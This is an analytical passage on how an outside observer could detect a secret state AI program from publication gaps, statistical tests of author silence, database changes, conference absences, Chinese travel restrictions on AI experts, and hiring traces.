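An observer needs a list of authors before checking who has stopped publishing, since anyone who starts with those who have stopped will always find some. In AI, conference papers are a good source for this list. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, collected 106,622 papers from 13 conferences. They followed CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments, in choosing the conferences, and took the records from OpenAlex and DBLP, a computer science bibliography. Their method would miss most people at the leading companies. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and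 colleagues, which found that only 8 of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers in which company staff took a leading author's role. The other employees have published too little for a drop to be noticeable.

Shared names are another source of error. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that participants in a 2019 Stanford workshop asked for more accurate ways to analyze authors' names automatically. The problem is acute for Chinese names, because many that differ in characters look identical in Latin letters. If a database merges two people who each publish two papers a year and one of them stops, the record falls from four papers to two, which looks like an ordinary bad year. If it splits one person into two, the old record stops while a new one begins. Splits are especially likely when somebody changes employer, because databases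 use affiliations to tell people apart. The false drop therefore appears just when an observer would be watching for a real one.

Topics have synonyms as well, so a group that merely adopts a new term can seem to have abandoned its subject. Khanbayov and Kurban had to combine "LLM" with "large language model", and note that authors at ACL tend to name the task while authors at ICML, a machine learning conference, tend to name the method. The definition of a topic can also greatly change the number of papers counted. In 2025, about 1,296 papers carried the topic label "large language models", but 3,720 had a keyword containing the phrase "language model".

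The observer then estimates how often each author normally publishes. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If an author averages λ papers a year, the probability of exactly k papers in a year is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

and the probability of none is e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. For an author who averages three papers a year, that is about 5 percent. Among 5,000 such authors, some 250 would have an empty year by chance. At one paper a year the probability is 37 percent, and more than 1,800 of the 5,000 would fall silent.

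Real output is less even than this. Conferences have fixed deadlines, and one project can yield several papers at once, often followed by a gap. The right-hand column below shows the results if the same authors publish papers in groups of three at random times.

| Average papers a year | Silent by chance, of 5,000, if papers arrive singly | Silent by chance, of 5,000, if papers arrive in threes |
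|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,839 (37 percent) | 3,583 (72 percent) |
| 3 | 249 (5 percent) | 1,839 (37 percent) |
| 6 | 12 (0.2 percent) | 677 (14 percent) |
| 12 | 0 | 92 (2 percent) |

An author who averages three papers a year but publishes them in bursts of three is as likely to have a year with no papers as an author who averages one paper a year. An observer can detect such bursts by checking how much the yearly counts vary. In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If the variance is clearly larger than the mean, the observer needs a model such as the negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for unevenness.

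The average is also only an estimate. Suppose an author published nine papers in three years and then none in the fourth. If her rate never changed, each paper was equally likely to fall in any of the four years, so the probability that none fell in the fourth is (3/4)⁹, or 7.5 percent. The simple calculation gave 5 percent because it treated her rate of three a year as known exactly. Choosing the most prolific authors adds to the error, because some of them will have had unusually productive years and their output would have fallen anyway. The observer can avoid this by using one period to choose the authors and a different one to estimate their rates.

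Publication delay can hide a move into a secret program, because papers already under review keep appearing after their author has joined. The newest months in any database are also incomplete, so everyone's output seems to drop at once. A fair comparison uses this year's records and the records the database held for last year at the same point in that year, and dates each paper from the day it first appeared online.

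Suppose a secret program recruits 100 of 5,000 authors who each average three papers a year, and all 100 stop publishing. After one full year, about 244 of the other authors will also have published nothing, by chance, so the recruits make up 29 percent of the authors without papers. Waiting a second year reduces the 244 to about 12 and raises the recruits' share to 89 percent. But if each author's papers come out in groups of three, about 660 of the other authors will have published nothing even after two years, and the recruits make up only 13 percent of those without papers.

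Testing a group instead of individuals helps, provided the observer counts each paper once. A laboratory of 20 researchers who each sign three papers a year has 60 authorships. Suppose that total falls to 40. If no two of the researchers share a paper, chance would produce a fall that large in well under 1 percent of years. If every paper has five of them as authors, the laboratory has gone from 12 papers to 8, which would happen by chance about 15 percent of the time.

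### Companies with their own reasons for silence

When a silence proves real, the main rival explanation is commercial secrecy.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers, as The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind today's language models. The technology blogger Joshua Berkowitz notes that DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers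 a year.

If both accounts are right, DeepMind publishes many papers but has stopped publishing on its most valuable topics, a pattern that would otherwise be the best evidence of a secret program. Illness and lost funding can't explain why a topic disappears in this way, but a company might also stop publishing on a topic to protect its products.

The embargo should cause a recognizable, temporary drop in publication, because it delays papers without reducing their number. An author who averages three papers a year, all of them strategic, would average 1.5 in the embargo's first year. Her chance of publishing nothing in a year would rise from 5 to 22 percent and then return to normal. A gap that lasts for years needs another explanation, such as a refusal to publish at all.

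Many AI companies have never published much research. Ioannidis and colleagues looked at all 317 private AI companies that were worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never taken a leading part in a scientific paper or preprint, and all 317 together produced about 0.1 percent of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI's work was influential, receiving nearly 40 percent of all citations in the study, but few of its staff published. The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many companies now announce their results, so an observer who counts only papers would mistake a change of format for a halt in publication.

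OpenAI's output in 2026 shows that a yearly count of papers can be a poor measure of a company's research. On 6 October it put 722 mathematical manuscripts on the software site GitHub at once, all produced by an unreleased model, according to 凤凰网's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026). A journal database would have missed them, and a count that included them would have shown an enormous jump unrelated to the number of people working there. On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. In both cases the company published results but withheld the system that produced them.

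Both companies have also sought significant control over what independent evaluators may publish about their models because they worry about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Safety may be another motive for secrecy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. If employees withhold research because they consider it dangerous, they will be doing roughly what Szilard asked physicists to do in 1939, and a foreign government may find it hard to believe that no state is behind their decision.

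Chinese companies have been more open about their models, as their technical reports of 2025 and 2026 show. If DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot stopped publishing such reports, its silence would be more informative than OpenAI's because it would depart from the company's usual practice. The change would still be ambiguous, because a company that has caught up with its rivals has more to hide from them than one that is still behind.

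The decline is visible across the industry, though it is milder than news about individual companies suggests. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the proportion of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen 14 percent since 2020. The five conferences in the first study accepted 6,389 papers in 2020 and 19,800 in 2025, so companies could have published far more papers even as their share fell.

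*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, explains why companies guard algorithmic insights, which it defines as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months because of such improvements. Although a stolen model is useful immediately, a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Techniques are also hard to keep secret. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

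The report describes five levels of protection. The lower ones are ordinary good practice, while the top two involve isolated facilities, staff vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help. A company that adopted them purely to keep out foreign spies would look almost exactly like one that the state had taken over, and a state that had taken over a company could explain the measures as protection against espionage.

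Observers might be able to distinguish commercial from military secrecy by checking whether an organization publishes its old work after the techniques become common knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, because rivals soon discover them or something better replaces them, while others remain valuable for years. Once competitors have published a technique, a company has little commercial reason to keep hiding its own version, and it may want credit for having been first. A military program has no such reason to publish. This check would take years, and companies may never bother to write up old work, so continued silence would be weak evidence of a military program.

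A drop in publication is more informative among university researchers, who need papers for their careers and usually have no product to protect. If several of them stop publishing on a subject that is still growing elsewhere, and none has joined a company or taken company funding, commercial secrecy is a much weaker explanation.

### When the record changes

Sometimes researchers publish as before but their papers disappear from the database. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) holds an estimated 90 percent or more of scholarly work published in China. On 1 April 2023 it cut off foreign users from several databases, including those for theses and conference proceedings, apparently because of a directive from the security services, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023).

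Foreign users regained access to CNKI in stages. In March 2024 they regained the conference proceedings and some theses, as a chart in East View's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024) shows. These theses were on literature, education and economics, while those in the other seven subject series, which include engineering and information technology, remained unavailable. *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), from the University of California's digital library (CDL), reports that the rest returned by April, but that the university subscribes to only four of the ten series, none of them in science or engineering. An observer who relied on CNKI from abroad would have seen Chinese engineering theses disappear in 2023 and reappear a year later, though anyone using the California subscription would have been missing many of them all along.

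Smaller changes are easier to overlook. CNKI temporarily removed some journal articles to check their copyright. MLex reports that CNKI has also begun removing papers that list AI systems as authors. Outside China, arXiv, where many AI researchers first post their papers, announced in October 2025 that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. A researcher who mostly wrote such papers could seem to have stopped publishing that autumn.

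Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, argues that the gaps in Chinese records follow a pattern. Random gaps would matter less, because they would affect every subject about equally. He cites a study of government policy documents which found that only about 80 percent of links still worked after two years, and that openness varied with whether a policy concerned citizens' daily lives or national security. China also broadened its espionage law in July 2023 and revised its state secrets law in May 2024, leaving it unclear in advance what counts as sensitive. Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes new rules on online military information, issued in February 2025, that involved as many as 10 military and state bodies. In response, cautious authors and editors could drop papers on military uses of AI even if nobody had started a new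 program.

A paper's deletion is not necessarily evidence of secret research. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China’s tech deficiencies get deleted?* discusses a study that weighed China's technological progress against its weaknesses. A government might find such a study embarrassing even if it had no secret research to hide.

An observer can take some simple precautions, such as saving dated copies of records while they are available, looking for the same authors in a second database, and checking whether publications on unrelated subjects fell at the same time. If agricultural theses disappeared in the same week as those on machine learning, the portal was probably the cause. Messingschlager recommends treating the disappearance of a source as data, but being slow to infer anyone's intentions from it.

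### Publishing as cover

A careful state would keep its researchers publishing, most simply by having them release work they had already finished. Someone who joins a secret program with nine finished drafts can keep publishing three papers a year for three years without doing any new work. A professor can also add her name to her students' papers. Counting only papers on which she is the lead author would expose this, but such papers are rarer, so she would be more likely to have a year without one even if she were not doing secret work.

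Writing new, harmless papers used to take researchers' time away from a secret project, but AI is reducing the time needed. A model that can produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts could presumably also write respectable papers on safe topics for a few hundred scientists. Publication counts for individual authors and groups would then look normal.

Topics are harder to fake than the number of papers. A researcher who worked on military planning and now publishes only on image compression has left a gap, however many papers she writes. To hide it, she would have to keep publishing on planning without revealing anything useful, and specialists might notice that her results were stale, as Peierls noticed that Heisenberg's lecture in Vienna contained nothing new. Stale results can also have an innocent explanation. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* finds that industry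 papers have documented their code and data better than academic ones since 2018, and suggests that companies may publish material that no longer gives them an edge. An observer should therefore expect dull papers from a company even if it has no secret program.

Because cover is possible, continued publication should hardly lower the observer's estimate.

### What published papers give away

Published papers can also show which civilian researchers collaborate with the military and on what, because they normally list the authors' employers and many acknowledge their funders. Databases don't always record these details well. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) avoids this problem by downloading papers from conference websites and extracting the bibliographic information directly from the files. The study uses this method to find partnerships between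 companies and universities, but it would also work for military institutes.

A single paper can reveal a lot. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a Chinese paper from that June with authors at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's freely available language model, to gather and process military intelligence. They called the tool ChatBIT and reported that its specialized training data contained only 100,000 military dialogue records. An outsider could learn from the paper who was working on the problem, which foreign model they had started from, and that the effort was modest. An outsider could not tell from it whether any unit used the tool, or whether a better, unpublished one existed.

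Larger studies combine many such documents. RAND (2026) analyzed PLA publications and statements to assess the direction, scope and difficulties of the army's AI program as of mid-2025. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used thousands of requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid for a contract, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests complement papers, which describe work already done, because they describe what the PLA still lacks and wants enough to pay for.

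Both sources are biased toward what the PLA allows people to see. The PLA advertises openly for AI software, so it isn't hiding its interest in the technology, and most of this material concerns open military research, not secret programs. Affiliations can also mislead. The analyst Alex Joske reported in 2018 that some Chinese military scientists published under civilian-sounding institution names, such as the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, which stood for the PLA's Information Engineering University. Once outsiders had worked out what that name meant, they could use it to identify the university's scientists as easily as if the papers had given the real one.

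Published ties may be most useful for choosing which topics to watch. Suppose a university laboratory has written papers with a military institute on the control of drone swarms every year since 2021. The joint papers then stop, though both partners still publish on other subjects and drone swarms remain a busy field elsewhere. Neither partner has customers, so commercial secrecy is a weaker explanation than it would be for DeepMind. The partners may have quarreled or run out of money. They may also still be publishing joint work without naming the institute, because a military co-author can lead foreign partners to stop working with a university. An observer can test for this by looking for swarm papers from the university that no longer mention the institute.

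## Conference absences and travel restrictions

A paper can appear at a foreign conference while all its authors stay at home. The conference program doesn't show their absence, and only people in the room notice that a student from another university is presenting the work. Travel can also change before publication does, because officials can cancel a researcher's trip in a day.

### What an observer can see

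Conference programs are the easiest record to collect, but for most participants they show only who wrote a paper. Invited talks are more useful because the organizers choose each speaker by name, and she normally gives the talk herself. If she withdraws, a saved copy of the earlier program will still list her. An observer needs recordings, photographs or a witness to find out who presented a poster.

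Senior researchers often send a co-author to present at conferences, frequently the student who did most of the work, so a single substitution is very weak evidence. A researcher who used to present her own work abroad every year but sends other people two years in a row is more unusual. If she also stops speaking at home and online, travel can't be the obstacle. To find out whether she needs permission to leave the country, outsiders usually have to rely on published rules, journalists' sources or the researcher herself.

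A whole group's absence from a conference looks much more striking than one person's, but how unlikely it is depends on whether people stay away for separate reasons or a shared one. Suppose ten researchers at a company regularly attend a conference, and each has a 30 percent chance of skipping it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten skip it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. If there is also a 5 percent chance each year of something that stops everybody, such as a frozen travel budget or a visa problem, all ten will be missing about one year in twenty. An observer who finds all ten missing can therefore be confident that the absences have a common cause, but still has to find out what it was.

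The decision to miss a conference may be the researcher's, the employer's or the state's. A researcher may have a new baby or dislike long flights. An employer may want to save money or fear that rivals will recruit its staff. A state may advise people not to go, require them to ask permission or stop them at the border. Only the state's decisions bear directly on whether a state program exists, and observers at the conference cannot distinguish them from the others.

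### China's controls, from advice to permission

China has tightened its controls on AI experts in several steps since early 2025. Nearly everything known about how the controls apply to AI comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

*China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a Reuters summary of what sources told the Wall Street Journal, describes the first reported step. Chinese authorities were discouraging executives in AI and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States and its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials on their return what they had done and whom they had met. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that this was not an outright ban, and that the instructions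 had gone out in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based.

Officials reportedly worried that travelers would reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced. They also feared that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as they thought had happened in 2018 when Canada arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request. The second fear would be a reason to keep people at home even if they knew no secrets.

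The Journal's two examples show how hard it can be to tell who made a decision. The decision was clearly Beijing's in 2024, when a founder of a major AI startup canceled a trip to the United States on its instructions. It is less clear why DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Asia Business Daily attributes his refusal to the official advice, but Timsina reports only that he declined. His company had become world-famous a few weeks earlier, so he may have been busy.

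In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek staff could no longer travel freely. According to NDTV's summary of the report, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that nobody had confirmed whether the rule came from the company or the authorities, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it covered.

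Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain in a discussion of public officials that an employer's custody of passports is an internal matter, whereas a ban that border officers enforce needs a formal decision by a competent authority. An employer's permission to travel does not protect anyone from such a ban. If DeepSeek took its staff's passports on its own initiative, their absence from foreign conferences would mainly show that the company was afraid of losing employees.

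Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, began in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. In December Meta announced that it was buying the company, for a reported $2 billion, and that Manus would close its operations in China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports, based on the Financial Times's three sources, that in March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two founders who lived in Singapore, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country.

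On 27 April the commission publicly ordered the companies to undo the deal. *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) points out that this was awkward because Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and earlier investors had been paid. By September Manus was running independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

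A new requirement in May covered far more people. Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel overseas if the government considered them strategically important. The requirement applied to any overseas destination, whereas the 2025 advice had concerned travel to the United States and its allies and had left the final decision to the traveler.

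### What the published rules contain

On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mostly covers safety warnings for tourists, travel applications and the agencies that handle them, and does not mention AI.

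Article 4 contains the important clause for researchers. As translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it allows the commerce department and other central authorities to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they violate rules on export control or technology trade in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The clause sets no time limit. Article 6 requires the authorities to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

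Readers disagree about how broadly this clause applies. Song and Guan hold that it requires a violation, so officials may not stop someone merely because of her occupation or employer, and that the regulation creates no new general system of exit approval. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, reads the clause more broadly in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026). It finds a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever there is a possible threat to national security, even if the person has not broken a particular export law, and cites the Manus case as a precedent. The wording favors Song and Guan's reading because it refers to a citizen who violates rules, but it also covers "other regulations", which could include many kinds of rules. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*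 (2026) that outsiders will know how China uses these powers only after it has applied them.

On either reading, the published clause differs from the permission system that Bloomberg described in May. Article 4 does not require an engineer who has broken no rule to ask permission before flying to a conference. If the May report is right, the requirement comes from another rule, possibly unpublished, or from pressure that companies and their staff are unwilling to resist.

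In the latest step, Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval to go abroad, even briefly. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), published by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, stresses that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted expert's family. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026) adds that two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already informed several people, and that Beijing planned to gradually expand the list.

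These accounts all repeat one Bloomberg story, so their agreement does not corroborate it. Sing Tao Daily, a Chinese-language newspaper, had its own source, an executive at a well-known mainland maker of AI chips. He said that his company stopped letting staff with access to secrets, himself included, travel abroad freely several years ago, and that even a trip to Hong Kong needed strict approval. His wife and children could still travel, and his children could still apply to study overseas. If he is right, some controls are much older than the headlines suggest, and restrictions on families are still far from universal.

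| Date | Measure | People affected | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States and its allies | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | Parent company holds passports | Key DeepSeek staff | Unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Exit ban during an investigation | Two founders of Manus | Unnamed sources, though the order against the sale is public |
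| May 2026 | Official approval for overseas travel | Leading experts at private AI companies | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Possible exit ban for breaking technology-trade rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |
| 28 September 2026 | Official approval for relatives' travel | Some executives' spouses and children | Unnamed sources |

### Why China might want to keep its experts at home

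The officials reportedly want to stop knowledge from flowing to the United States, which explains some details that a wish for secrecy does not. DeepSeek publishes its models and long technical reports, and in September 2026, the same month as the report about families, it named about 590 contributors to one of those technical reports. A government that wanted to hide the company's staff would hardly have allowed this. The government could still have good reason to stop engineers from leaving, because they know much that the technical reports omit and foreign companies could hire them.

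The rule for families also fits this aim. An engineer whose family is already abroad can more easily decide to stay there, and outsiders quoted by Newtalk suspect that officials want to prevent this. Preventing leaks explains the rule less well, because an engineer's child is unlikely to reveal how to train a model.

The sale of Manus cannot have started the restrictions, because the advice against American travel and the report about DeepSeek's passports came at least nine months before Meta announced the purchase, and the chip executive's restrictions are older still. The sale may well have sped up the tightening. Bloomberg reported that officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after the purchase, and according to InternetUA, the approval requirement dates from the beginning of 2026, only weeks after the announcement. Manus had shown that a whole team could move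 to Singapore and join an American company within half a year. But 黃 notes that no evidence shows the case directly caused the restrictions on experts and their families.

The comparison with rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, suggests a more general policy. Asia Times describes controls that Chinese authorities have tried out in parts of the country since June 2025, when state media reported on a wave of resignations among top managers at state-owned companies in the industry. The authorities barred such managers from working for similar companies overseas for three years. Employees in key posts had to tell the Communist Party in advance if their children planned to study abroad, and the families of core staff had to apply well before any foreign trip. Company documents carried digital watermarks that raised an alarm if the documents turned up overseas.

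China treats rare-earth engineers this way because it leads the world in separating these metals and foreign competitors want to hire people who can do it. That explanation doesn't require a secret weapons program. The measures for AI experts look so similar that a state with no secret AI program could easily have adopted them. Commentators cited by Asia Times also expected the September regulation to be aimed mainly at batteries, solar panels and rare earths.

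These restrictions are compatible with a secret program. Its managers would want to keep their staff in the country and might want to keep the families there too. A broad rule would help them, because nobody could use it to distinguish fifty people in a secret laboratory from hundreds of others who also couldn't travel abroad. But the restrictions are weak evidence of such a program if the government would probably have imposed them without one.

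### A rule for everyone and an exception for one

A travel restriction that covers a whole class of people mainly shows how much the state values them. According to Newtalk, China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and the heads of state companies, and sometimes by their families. The restrictions now also cover leading engineers at private AI companies, which suggests that Beijing regards them as a strategic asset. Inferring a particular project from the restrictions would repeat the mistake of the CIA analysts who took official enthusiasm for Soviet cybernetics as proof of a national program.

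The rule also makes each later absence less informative. Suppose that, before the rule, 90 percent of leading researchers inside a secret program missed every foreign conference in a given year, compared with 20 percent of those outside it, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. An observer who gave a researcher odds of 1 to 10 of belonging to the program, or about 9 percent, would raise this estimate to 31 percent after she missed a year of conferences. If the rule increases the share of outsiders who stay home to 70 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the same absence raises the estimate only to 11 percent. These numbers are invented, but the ratio must fall whenever a rule keeps many uninvolved people at home.

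A travel restriction that the general rule doesn't explain can be more informative. Suppose officials suddenly require a mathematician at a provincial university to get permission to travel. She has no company, her field has no obvious commercial use, and her colleagues still travel freely. Suppose also that in a given year an observer would hear of such a restriction for 1 percent of similar mathematicians who aren't in a secret program and 20 percent of those who are. If the observer had put the odds that she was in one at 1 to 100, they would now be 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 percent. She probably still isn't in a secret program, but her recent papers and her department's recent visitors would be worth checking.

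The case of the Manus founders is a reason not to read too much into such absences. In March 2026 the founders, two prominent AI specialists who lived in Singapore, went to a meeting in Beijing and did not come back because of a dispute over the sale of their company. Without the Financial Times's report, an observer might well have concluded that the state had recruited them. Gordon notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving while it considers investigating them, so any unexplained exit ban may stem from a business or criminal matter. Under Article 6, even the person banned from leaving may not know the reason.

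Exceptions will also become harder to interpret if officials keep adding names to the list, as Bloomberg's sources expect. A new name might then mean only that officials had extended the list to the next tier of companies, so observers would have to ask whether the new person resembles the people already on it.

Sometimes an expert whom a travel restriction should cover keeps traveling. Officials may think she knows nothing sensitive, in which case her trips are weak evidence that she is not part of a secret program. Or they may trust her to bring back useful information. Chinese travelers have had to tell the authorities whom they met since at least 2025, and Iraq sent its people to a detonation conference in 1989 to gain knowledge for its bomb program.

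### Absences that begin outside China

Foreign governments and conference organizers also keep Chinese researchers away. In late March 2026, NeurIPS, which Gordon calls the premier conference for AI research, announced that it would not accept papers from Chinese companies under US sanctions. The organizers had received legal advice that reviewing such work could break US law. After Chinese organizations called for a boycott, NeurIPS quickly withdrew the rule, blaming a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

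The ban was brief, but it could still reduce the number of Chinese papers at NeurIPS in 2026, because some authors may have sent their papers elsewhere before the organizers changed their minds and others may have joined the boycott. A drop would therefore be poor evidence of a change inside Chinese laboratories. The companies most likely to be missing are also the ones an observer would most like to watch, because the US government often sanctions companies for suspected links to the Chinese military. To tell whether the ban and boycott or secrecy explained their absence, the observer could check whether the same companies' papers appeared at a conference outside the United States a few months later.

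American visa decisions create a similar bias. A consulate may refuse a researcher's application or not decide until the conference is over. Consular officers are likely to look hardest at applicants from universities with military ties, so an absence that seems to result from Chinese travel restrictions may have been caused by an American visa decision. Readers of a conference program can't tell that an author was refused a visa unless the author has complained publicly.

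Travel costs and venues affect every laboratory's attendance. A laboratory in Hangzhou can send six people to Singapore for much less than to San Diego, so its attendance will rise and fall as a conference moves around the world. In 2025 NeurIPS met in both San Diego and Mexico City, and an observer who watched only one site would have missed anyone who went to the other. Five leading AI conferences accepted about three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, and travel budgets and conference halls probably have not grown as fast, so a smaller share of authors will probably attend. Where organizers allow remote talks, many people who could travel will present remotely instead.

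An observer can learn more by following the same person across several kinds of event than by counting empty places at one. The main causes should leave different patterns, at least in simple cases:

| Cause | Events in the United States | Events in other foreign countries | Events in China | Online talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US visa refusal | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| China's 2025 advice | Mostly absent | Less often present in countries allied with the United States | Present | Present |
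| A Chinese exit ban | Absent | Absent | Present | Possible |
| A small travel budget | Absent if far away | Absent if far away | Present | Present |
| A secret program without a cover story | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the Manus founders could still travel within China during their exit ban, so they could have spoken at a conference in Shanghai. Travel rules are a much weaker explanation when someone also disappears from domestic meetings without having fallen ill or changed careers.

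Absence from online talks is a less reliable sign than it used to be. Song and Guan advise technology companies to ask whether remote access or even a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad, and to keep written records of what core staff may discuss on foreign trips. A cautious company lawyer who reads this may cancel a harmless video talk for fear of a state rule that might not apply, in which case the absence would be the employer's decision.

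The managers of a secret program could also make their recruits look like researchers under an exit ban. They would only have to let the recruits give an occasional talk in Beijing about old work. The general travel rules would then seem to explain why nobody saw them abroad.

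## Recruitment drives and job moves

A researcher who has stopped traveling may still be in her old job. If she has joined a secret laboratory, her hiring is likely to have left traces, because somebody had to find, persuade and vet her and give her a place to work, and other people usually learn a little at each step. Many researchers also announce job changes on public profiles.

### From the first approach to the first day

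A secret employer can avoid most of these traces, but usually at some cost.

| Step | What outsiders might see | How a secret employer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising the job | The skills, the place and any clearance requirement | Ask trusted people for names, or hire through an ordinary-looking company |
| Approaching candidates | People who decline may talk | Approach only people who already work under secrecy rules |
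| Security clearance | Investigators question friends and former employers | Start with people who hold a clearance |
| Relocation | Families move to a place with no AI industry | Put the laboratory in an existing hub |
| Public profile | A vague new entry, or a deleted profile | Ask recruits to leave their profiles alone |
| Departure | A farewell with no destination | Provide a cover employer, or borrow people part-time |

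Advertising is the easiest hiring step to skip because employers tend to fill middle and senior posts through referrals, recruiting firms and professional networks anyway (Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, *Assessing China's AI Workforce*, 2023). Former colleagues are especially useful because they know who is good and what each person worked on. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, which Apple is suing. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to extract confidential information from job candidates.

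Candidates who decline are a bigger problem. If one in three accepts, a project that wants 300 people has to approach 900, and 600 people outside the project then know that somebody is recruiting. Each may know very little, but some of them will tell each other what they heard.

*The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, illustrates how slow American military hiring is with an invented soldier who would have to leave the service, earn a degree and reapply through a process that may take over a year. Because vetting takes time, a state in a hurry would probably start with people who already hold clearances, which rules out many of the best candidates. A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory puts the foreign-born share of researchers at "well over 50%", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025),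 a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI on how the United States could run a national project to build AI far beyond human ability.

Harris and Harris also recommend new buildings far from any city, because spies can easily hide listening equipment in a crowded city. Some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco, but Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would move rather than be left behind. Such a move would be conspicuous, since about 85 percent of the jobs that leading American AI laboratories advertise are in San Francisco. A state that cared more about hiding the project than about preventing eavesdropping would keep it in the city.

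### What observers have learned from profiles and advertisements

In June 2013 the Washington Post published the code names of several National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programs, including NUCLEON, MARINA and MAINWAY. The privacy researcher Chris Soghoian then searched LinkedIn for profiles containing those words from people in Maryland, where the agency has its headquarters, according to Techdirt's *Discovering Names Of Secret NSA Surveillance Programs Via LinkedIn* (2013). One profile listed 23 tools, among them TRAFFICTHIEF and WEBCANDID, which seemed to be further code names. ClearanceJobs' *Job Seekers Leak NSA Program Names on LinkedIn* (2013) noted that the NSA's own résumé guidelines told people not to name classified programs.

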